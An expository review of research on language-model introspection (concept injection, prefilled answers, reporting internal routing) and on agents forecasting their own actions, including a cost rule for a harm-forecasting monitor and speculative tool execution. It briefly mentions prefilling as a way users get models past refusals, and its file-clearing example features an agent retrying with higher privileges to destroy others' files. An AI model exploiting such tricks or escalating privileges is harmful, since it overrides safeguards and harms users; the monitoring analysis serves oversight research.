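Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained language models to answer factual questions about their own computations. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. Geiping uses the word for reports on internal facts that hold whether or not the model reports them, that the text doesn't reveal, and that anyone with full access to the network can check.

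His main example is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the small model he tested most, has 32 experts in each of these layers and uses four per token. He typically asks the model something like which expert in layer 17 the router ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. Ordinary training never gives the model this information, but the software that runs the model can read it from the router.

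Other questions covered the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens at an earlier point, and what it would have predicted there if it had stopped at an intermediate layer. Geiping trained the models first on fixed templates and then on conversations the models had generated, so they could answer these questions in ordinary dialogue.

In this kind of training, the correct answers have to come from the current weights. Suppose a researcher records that the router sent "cat" to expert 12, but by the time the model trains on this example, its weights have changed and the router sends "cat" to expert 5. The model's activations now point to expert 5, so it can only learn the answer "12" from the surrounding text, by picking up which numbers tend to go with which words, as an outsider could. Geiping therefore reads each label from the same forward pass that computes the loss. Records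 of a model's behaviour go out of date in a similar way.

He also kept a table of the most common answer for each word, layer and type of question. Training examples that the table already answered correctly counted only a tenth as much. The table then served as a baseline. These results are for LFM2.5 after both stages of training, with a separate model for each group of questions.

| What the model had to report | Random guess | Lookup table | Trained model |
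|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Expert at a given rank | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Its likeliest next token, other than the one that followed | below 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How spread out its next-token probabilities were | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| Token it favoured at an intermediate layer | below 0.01% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
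| Layer at which its prediction settled | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

A model trained only to name the highest-ranked expert did best, at 70.5%. On the questions the lookup table got wrong, it still scored 62.5%, so it had learned much more than which expert usually goes with which word. But the models barely learned to report the top expert's share and were hardly better than the table at naming the layer where a prediction settled.

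The table is a fairly weak baseline because it uses only the word itself, while the router's choice also depends on the surrounding sentence. A second language model trained on the same questions about the first would be a stronger baseline. Without that cross-prediction test, it is unclear how much of the trained model's advantage comes from privileged access.

Geiping tested cases in which the text stays the same and the internal state changes. Running a prompt alongside others rather than alone can cause tiny rounding differences, which occasionally make the router switch between two almost tied experts. The trained model usually named one of the two but could only guess which one the router had chosen. The two states are nearly identical, so this is a severe test. When he changed the routing deliberately, models that had been through both stages of training reported the new routing significantly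 more accurately than chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one. These results suggest that the models partly read their actual state, but not very precisely.

The training lowered some test scores, although the abstract reports no loss of ability. LFM2.5's school maths scores mostly stayed close to the original, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68.5% to 39.0% after training on the intermediate-layer questions. Qwen3.6 lost almost 30 points on school maths after the first stage of training on next-token questions. Geiping expects better training settings to fix such losses.

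Learning to report these facts also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On hypothetical questions of the kind Binder and colleagues used, LFM2.5 scored 41.3% before training and 39.9% after both stages of training on all twelve types of question. Geiping also tested whether training made the network easier for outsiders to read, as Premakumar and colleagues' work suggests it might, but linear probes were about as accurate after training as before.

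Developers who only want to know which expert was active don't need this training, because the software can log it. Geiping notes that an agent could also look up such facts with a tool. Training matters more if the model is meant to use information about its own state while it works, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also change a model's internal state and see whether it notices. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Unlike Geiping, he did not train the models for the task.

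To get a list of numbers representing a concept such as dust, he recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, asked whether it detected anything, and added the numbers to the activations of one layer while it answered.

The model had to report an injection before it wrote the injected word. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from the odd word in its own text, as any reader could. It also had to name the concept correctly.

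Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while very strong ones dominated the answer. For example, a model with "dust" injected began to describe a speck of dust. In one failed trial, a model with "ocean" injected said that the ocean remained calm while denying that it had noticed anything.

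Lindsey checked two simpler explanations. An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question, but it didn't do so on unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. Or the model might claim to detect a thought because that let it talk about the injected concept. In another version, he asked the model to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect a thought. It still detected 18% of injections.

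The ability was narrow. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answer suggested awareness of the injected concept for 2 of 50 injections. Pretrained models without chat training falsely reported injections about as often as they correctly identified real ones. Lindsey suggests that a fairly simple mechanism could explain the results, such as a circuit that responds to activations that are unusual for the context.

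### Words put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the problem of an agent in a loop, which has to tell its own outputs from other input. Developers can prefill a model's answer, which means they write the beginning themselves and the model continues as if it had written those words. Some users exploit this to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

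Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident. But when he had injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, before the prefilled answer, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread.

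Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, so the model wasn't just confused by the disturbance. Injecting the concept of bread after the prefilled answer, into the question about whether the model had meant it, didn't work either, so the model's judgement depended on its activations from before the word appeared. Injection worked best at a layer slightly more than halfway through the network, earlier than in the detection experiment, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

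In Lindsey's experiment, activations computed before the answer seem to act as a record of what the model was going to say, similar to the efference copy, the nervous system's record of its own movement commands. The model accepts a word as its own if the word fits this record, and otherwise disowns it. The experiment suggests that some models can partly identify their own words from their earlier activations, although nothing in the input marks them.

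The brain uses an efference copy to predict what a movement will feel like, whereas the model's record concerns only the word itself. That record may also not be of an intention. Lindsey injected the concept into the sentence the model had read, so the model might have judged that "bread" was a sensible response to the sentence as its network now represented it. The paper says that models could reread the input, consult an earlier prediction, or do some of both.

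An agent doesn't need self-prediction to know what it wrote, because the surrounding software can label every token with its source. Those labels don't show whether the text matched what the model was about to say, but a developer can measure that more directly by checking how much probability the model gave each token just before it appeared.

### What the input already reveals

In their May 2026 reply, Singh and colleagues dispute how much such experiments show about introspection. They begin with studies in which a model predicts labels computed from its own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models short statements about people's actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. Each statement had a label based on the activations it had produced in the same model. After seeing many examples, the models could predict the labels of new statements, and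 Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could monitor their activations.

Some of the labels came from a classifier trained to recognise unethical actions. The models could therefore have succeeded by noticing that the labels followed ethics, without consulting their activations. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels at random before training the classifier. The new classifier's labels still depended entirely on the activations but no longer had an obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell to roughly that of always guessing the more common label.

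Other labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most. For these, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors that represent the words before the first layer. It predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so privileged access isn't needed to explain the models' accuracy.

They found the same with a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models received false claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict how strongly their activations would represent the true answer and the false one, choosing from three bands for each. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that received only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. The classifier trained on hundreds of examples, while the model saw 30 in its prompt. The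 comparison therefore shows that the input contains enough information to get these scores, but not that the model used it.

### Unusual activations and manipulated prompts

A classifier that sees only the input can't explain Lindsey's results, because the injected concept wasn't in the input. Singh and colleagues object that a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual, without knowing that anyone had changed its activations. In Lindsey's design, the trials where something was unusual were exactly the trials where the activations had been changed.

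They therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and put a passage in the prompt insisting that the model was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up all the time. A model that monitors its activations for tampering should not report an injection in these trials.

Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 11% of trials with a real injection, 49% of trials with a manipulated prompt, and none of the ordinary trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B also often mistook manipulated prompts for injections.

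The researchers then gave the models a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as manipulated prompts. It labelled only 28% of manipulated prompts correctly and answered that nothing had happened for 55%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

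This is a good objection to Lindsey's design, but it doesn't show that Claude relies on the same shortcut. Outside researchers can't inject concepts into Claude, so Singh and colleagues used five open models. They searched for the layer at which each model detected injections best. For Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 of 80, while Lindsey's best layer was about two-thirds of the way through. Activations so close to the input still mostly represent the words themselves, so a concept injected at layer 2 may affect later layers much as an extra word in the prompt would.

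The models' failure to identify manipulated prompts is also ambiguous. The passage was visible, so a model could have spotted it just by reading. A model that labelled only 28% of these trials correctly may have misunderstood the question, which would also make its answers about injections less informative.

### A test for monitoring

A better experiment would vary separately whether researchers directly change the activations and whether the resulting state is unusual for the context. For example, researchers could inject the concept of music while a model is writing about a concert, which changes its activations without making its state unusual. They could also use a prompt that demands the model talk about olives in the middle of a tax question, which makes its state unusual without directly changing its activations.

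| Trial | A model that detects changed activations | A model that detects anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Injected concept that fits the context | Reports an injection | Reports nothing |
| Injected concept that doesn't fit | Reports an injection | Reports an injection |
| Strange prompt, no injection | Reports nothing | Reports an injection |
| Ordinary prompt, no injection | Reports nothing | Reports nothing |

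Lindsey's experiment used ordinary prompts and injections that didn't fit the context, and both models give the same answers in these cases. Singh and colleagues added the strange prompts. Injections that fit the context would complete the test, though researchers would need to check that they were strong enough to affect the network.

Even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether the model represents its own states as such. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If injections always make activations larger, this rule will detect them reliably without introspection. Researchers could test for the rule by making activations large without an injection, and by using injections that don't make activations larger.

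A poor score wouldn't rule out monitoring either. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system might represent the contents of its own state without knowing how they got there, much as people can have a tune in their head without knowing where they heard it.

For stronger evidence, researchers would have to look inside the network for the components that produce the reports and switch them off. If the model kept writing about the injected concept but stopped reporting an injection, that would suggest a separate monitoring mechanism. Researchers could also test whether the model uses the information in other ways. For example, an agent that detects a disturbance and double-checks its next command, without anyone asking about its internal state, is using the information for control.

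Training can make detection much more reliable. Singh and colleagues cite a version of Qwen2.5 32B, trained specifically for the task, that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. They point out that such training may install a mechanism for that one task, so the result is weak evidence of what models can do without it. Such a mechanism could still be enough for a developer who wants an alarm for tampering, provided it also works on kinds of interference that were absent from its training.

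## When a forecast of oneself is worth acting on

The obvious way to find out what a model would do is to run it, so a simulation module is useful mainly where running the model is a poor option. For a short answer, drafting the answer is usually better than forecasting it.

A forecast is most clearly worth acting on when the action can't be undone. An agent that clears old files from a server can safely draft its delete command, but it can't safely run the command to find out what happens. Unless it has a copy of the server to test on, it has to forecast the result.

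When a run is harmless but long, a forecast of failure saves work only if it comes early. Sometimes the forecast must also guide a choice between runs. A company with five agents and a two-hour job could give the job to all five and keep the best result, but it would pay for ten hours of work. With a rough forecast of each agent's chance of success, it could run only the most promising one.

### A rule for forecasting

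Suppose the module examines each action the agent intends to take and makes the agent ask its user first whenever it forecasts harm. Whether this is worthwhile depends on six quantities:

- q, the chance that the intended action is harmful
- d, the share of harmful actions the module catches
- L, the loss avoided by catching one
- f, the share of good actions the module blocks by mistake
- G, the value lost by blocking a good action, here the delay while the user answers
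- c, the cost of making the forecast

The module meets a harmful action with probability q and catches a share d of them, so it saves q·d·L per action on average. It meets a good action with probability 1 − q and blocks a share f of them, which loses (1 − q)·f·G. It costs c every time. Forecasting therefore beats acting without a check when

q·d·L > c + (1 − q)·f·G

With the illustrative values q = 0.02, d = 0.6, f = 0.05, G = 4 and c = 1, the right side is about 1.2. If a harmful action loses 500, the left side is 6.0 and the module is worth using, but if the loss is only 50, the left side falls to 0.6 and it isn't. The two sides are equal at a loss of about 100.

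This rule leaves out a third option, asking the user every time. The table gives the average loss per action for each option, assuming that asking always prevents the harm.

| Loss from a harmful action | Act without a check | Forecast, and ask if it predicts harm | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

At a loss of 500, the module is much better than no check, but always asking is better still because the module misses 40% of harmful actions. With these numbers, forecasting is the best option only for losses between about 100 and 340. Forecasting would never be the best option if it used more resources than asking, which can easily happen when the agent simulates several steps ahead and each forecast takes dozens of model calls.

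The module is worth running in more cases if it runs only on risky actions. Suppose all the harm comes from the quarter of actions that change files, so q is 0.08 for those and zero for the rest. For a loss of 50, the left side of the rule is then 2.4 for file-changing actions and the right side is still about 1.2, so forecasting is worthwhile for them.

Measuring d and f is hard. When the module blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so the agent's log can't show whether the alarm was false. Developers could run blocked actions in a copy of the environment to check. They should also compare the module with one that only tells the agent to think again, since Che and colleagues found that, in a text game, training on coin flips produced most of the gain that forecast training did. The pause alone might likewise prevent some of the harm that the module prevents.

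False alarms are also a problem, even at a rate of 5%. In the example, the module correctly stops 12 actions in 1,000 and wrongly stops 49, so about four out of five of its questions to the user are unnecessary. Users who get used to this may start approving everything without reading it, and then asking no longer prevents harm.

### When the system sees its own forecast

The rule assumes that a forecast doesn't change what the agent intends to do, but an agent that reads the forecast may act differently. Suppose the module forecasts that the agent will run the delete command with probability 0.8. After reading this, the agent becomes more careful and runs the command with probability 0.3, so the forecast is no longer accurate.

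Let p be the forecast probability that the agent will take some action A, and let r(p) be the probability that it takes A after reading p. The forecast is accurate only if

r(p) = p

A value of p that satisfies this is a fixed point of r, and some agents don't have one. If the module has to name a single action and the agent always does the opposite, every forecast is wrong. Forecasting a probability instead doesn't help if the agent takes A whenever p is below one half and refuses otherwise, because r(p) is then always 0 or 1 and never equals p.

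A milder contrarian, told that it will take A with probability p, takes A with probability 1 − p. The forecast has a fixed point at p = 1/2, since the agent, told "50%", will take A half the time.

More generally, there is at least one fixed point if r is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause a sudden jump in behaviour. The difference r(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0, because r(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 at p = 1, because r(1) is at most 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a fixed point.

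Finding the fixed point can still be difficult. If the module forecasts 0.8 for the milder contrarian, observes a rate of 0.2 and changes its forecast to match, the agent's rate goes back to 0.8, and both keep alternating between 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging the old forecast with the observed rate gives the fixed point, 0.5, in one step. For a language model, though, the module would have to estimate r by running the agent many times at each value of p it tries, which removes much of the benefit of forecasting.

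There may also be several fixed points. An agent whose behaviour shifts towards whatever it reads about itself might have one at 0.1 and another at 0.9. Both forecasts would be accurate, but after reading one of them the agent would probably delete the files. A module that selects forecasts only for accuracy would have no basis for choosing the safer one.

Designers can avoid most of this by sending the forecast to a separate monitor instead of the agent, and checking it against the agent's draft. They can also have the module forecast only the server's response to a given command, because that forecast stays accurate even if the agent chooses a different command.

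### Ideal agents that predict themselves

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, the ideal agent that predicts itself instead of planning. At each step it estimates a value for every available action:

value of a = expected future reward if the agent takes a now and then behaves as its self-model predicts

The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. Its self-model then learns from that choice, so later estimates assume slightly better behaviour, and the agent keeps improving on the behaviour it predicts.

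For the file-clearing agent, suppose as before that a successful deletion scores 10, a refusal scores −2, asking the user scores 6, and the server refuses a quarter of the time. Retrying with higher privileges after a refusal would destroy other people's files and score −40. The best plan is to run the command and give up if the server refuses, which scores 7 on average. But if the self-model gives a 50% chance that the agent will retry, running the command scores only 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−40)) = 2.25 on average, so the agent asks the user.

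In fact the agent would never retry, because after a refusal it would compare −2 with −40 and give up. But as long as it keeps asking, it never gets a refusal, so it may never correct its self-model. The agent then correctly predicts everything it does but still gets 6 instead of 7.

Catt and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, the gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero in expectation, where the expectation is taken over the agent's own beliefs about the world. The agent must include the true environment among the environments it considers, and its own policy among the policies it considers. It must also be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that it can't be much further from optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one's, it must be less than about 1.11 times as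 far from optimal. This last assumption is meant to exclude problems like the one in the example, where the agent's self-model is wrong only about what follows the action it avoids.

Later work examined the second and third assumptions.

Self-AIXI's choices depend on the list of policies it considers, so adding its own policy to the list changes that policy. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two agents that model each other, and conclude that the list has to be a fixed point that already contains the agents that use it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that Catt and colleagues assumed such a list without constructing one, and constructs one with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. If a program queries the oracle about its own next action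 and then does the opposite, the oracle answers at random, so the program takes each action with probability one half, which is the fixed point. No ordinary program can run such an oracle exactly, but for some of these oracles a program can compute successive approximations that converge on the right answers.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that their third assumption would hold except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. For any fixed number of planning steps, including Self-AIXI's single step, they constructed an environment and a set of starting beliefs with which the agent never learns to respond optimally, even though its beliefs don't rule out the true environment. Their proof builds on earlier work on dogmatic beliefs, which make an agent so sure that departing from its habits will be punished that it never does. They also proved that if agents plan further and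 further ahead over time, and their calculations become more and more exact, each one ends up responding almost optimally according to its own beliefs.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, solved the problem differently: they made Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability at each step. The file-clearing agent would then sometimes run the delete command, get a refusal and give up, and its self-model would come to predict that it does not retry. They proved, without the third assumption, that this agent performs within a small margin of the best possible, as long as its beliefs allow for the truth. The margin depends on how often it acts at random. For a related agent in the same paper, coming within 0.1 of the best score on a scale from 0 to 1 requires acting at random at most once in 10,000 steps, if each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the previous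 one's.

Acting at random is a poor choice when some actions can't be undone. Random actions teach an agent that it gives up after a refusal, but they will also occasionally make it retry with higher privileges. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents meeting some stronger standards of long-run optimality are certain to die eventually, so they aimed for a weaker standard.

The related agent AIQI predicts only its total future reward for each action, not its own actions or its next input. Kim and Lee proved that it also becomes nearly optimal, so even an ideal agent doesn't need a simulation module to act well. However, AIQI has to learn from its own behaviour. If it learns from another agent's log, it learns what each action is worth when that other agent makes the later decisions, so it may choose badly.

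Self-prediction may have a larger advantage when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent could have any of eight equally likely policies, and it is dealing with an exact copy of itself. If it models itself and the other agent separately, it starts with 8 × 8 = 64 possible combinations, compared with eight if it knows the two match. In the theory, an agent's total excess surprise over its lifetime is at most the negative logarithm of the probability it first gave to the truth, which is 6 bits for the separate models and 3 for the joint one. Meulemans and colleagues stress that these are upper limits, so the joint model won't always do better. An agent that expects similarity where there is none will learn more slowly.

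All of these proofs ignore how much computation is used, which amounts to setting c to zero in the forecasting rule. They show what self-prediction could achieve in the long run, but not whether a particular forecast is worth the computation it takes. Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five small environments. Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

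### Starting work on a guess

A forecast can be useful even when it is often wrong, provided the system checks it before relying on it. Computer processors guess which instruction will come next, start working on it, and discard the work if the guess was wrong. This is called speculative execution, and Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, applied it to agents:

1. While the main model is reasoning, a faster model guesses its next action.
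2. The software carries out the guessed action and hides the result.
3. When the main model chooses its action, the software compares it with the guess.
4. If they match, the main model gets the stored result at once. If they don't, the software discards the result and carries out the chosen action as usual.

The main model never sees the guess before choosing, so the self-reference problem doesn't arise.

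In an ordinary loop, according to *TomasuLLM* (2026), each turn takes as long as the model's response plus the slowest tool call that follows it. Speculation lets these overlap. With one tool call per turn and a share h of correct guesses, the average saving is

h × min(tool time, model time − guessing time)

Suppose the model reasons for 8 seconds, guessing its next action takes 1 second, and the tool takes 5. A correct guess saves 5 seconds. If 55% of guesses are correct, the average turn falls from 13 seconds to about 10.3, a saving of 21%. Guessing one action ahead can save at most half the time, because the saving can't exceed the shorter of the reasoning time and the tool time.

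*SPORK* (2026) notes that agents spend a growing share of their time waiting for tools as models get faster. But faster reasoning also leaves less time for a tool call to run while the model is still reasoning. If the model in the example reasoned for only 2 seconds, a correct guess would save just 1 second.

Ye and colleagues report that up to 55% of guesses were correct and that waiting fell by up to 20% across games, online shopping and web search. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) reports savings of at least 10% per turn. The savings depend on how slow the tool is, how accurate the guesses are and how long the model takes to write.

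Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, saved more time by guessing several actions ahead. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model works ahead in an isolated copy of the environment, while a 27-billion-parameter model makes the official decisions. If the large model's next action matches the small model's first guess, the system also accepts the rest of the small model's steps. This cut the time by 18.6% on telecom customer-service tasks and by 44.9% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps. Judging by the reported figures, guessing one action ahead already saved about 40% on AppWorld, so much of the saving there came from ordinary speculation.

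The system matched the ordinary agent's overall accuracy on the telecom tasks but completed slightly fewer tasks on AppWorld. One likely reason is that the large model never approves the later steps individually. The small model's policy replaces the large model's for part of the task, so this form of speculation can change the agent's actions as well as its speed.

### Who makes the best guess

Even a sensible guess is useless unless it matches the agent's actual call, including details such as the search terms. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) found that smaller Qwen models often failed to predict the next call of a 4-billion-parameter agent from the same family. The agent predicted its own next call better, without being trained to do so. This is encouraging for self-prediction, but the agent was also the largest model in the comparison, so a fairer test would include a different model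 of the same size.

*SPORK* also has the agent guess for itself. When the main model starts reasoning, the software makes a copy and forces it to write a tool call immediately. The copy can produce the exact call that the main model writes about 2,000 tokens later. This is practical evidence that a model can sometimes forecast the outcome of its own reasoning, while the ethical dilemmas given to GPT-5.2 only suggested it. The early call is useful even after the reasoning ends, because the main model can check the copy's tokens instead of generating them all, which saves 35% to 50% of the work of writing the call.

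A log of past behaviour can help too. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) gives the guessing model a record of earlier tasks, including its wrong guesses, so that model can learn from them without requiring changes to the agent's own model.

The system can also predict the tool's result. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a model that predicts the likely output of a slow database query and continues reasoning from it. When the real output arrives, the software keeps the reasoning if the prediction was close enough and otherwise restarts from the real output. *AOSpec* (2026) predicts both the tool's results and the agent's actions.

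### What a wrong guess costs

For speculation, the forecasting rule compares the value of the time saved with the resources used on guessing and on discarded work. More guesses raise the chance of a match, but the gain from each extra guess shrinks quickly. In an invented example, the first guess is right 55% of the time, the second adds 15 percentage points and the third adds 5. If a match saves 5 seconds, the three guesses save an average of 2.75, 0.75 and 0.25 seconds respectively, but each takes a similar amount of computation and an extra tool call.

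Acting early on a self-forecast only works if a wrong guess does no lasting harm. *Speculate with Memory* limits early work to operations without side effects, such as fetching a page or reading a record. *AOSpec* allows changes to files and processes if the system can isolate and reverse them, and excludes everything else. Even a read-only operation can have consequences outside the system, since a web search sends the query to another company whether or not the agent uses the result.

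The file-clearing agent could therefore check which files are locked based on a guess about its next action. It could also run the deletion early on a snapshot of the server and apply the changes only once it issues the same command. But it can't take back an email to the files' owners, so it should not send one until it has decided to.
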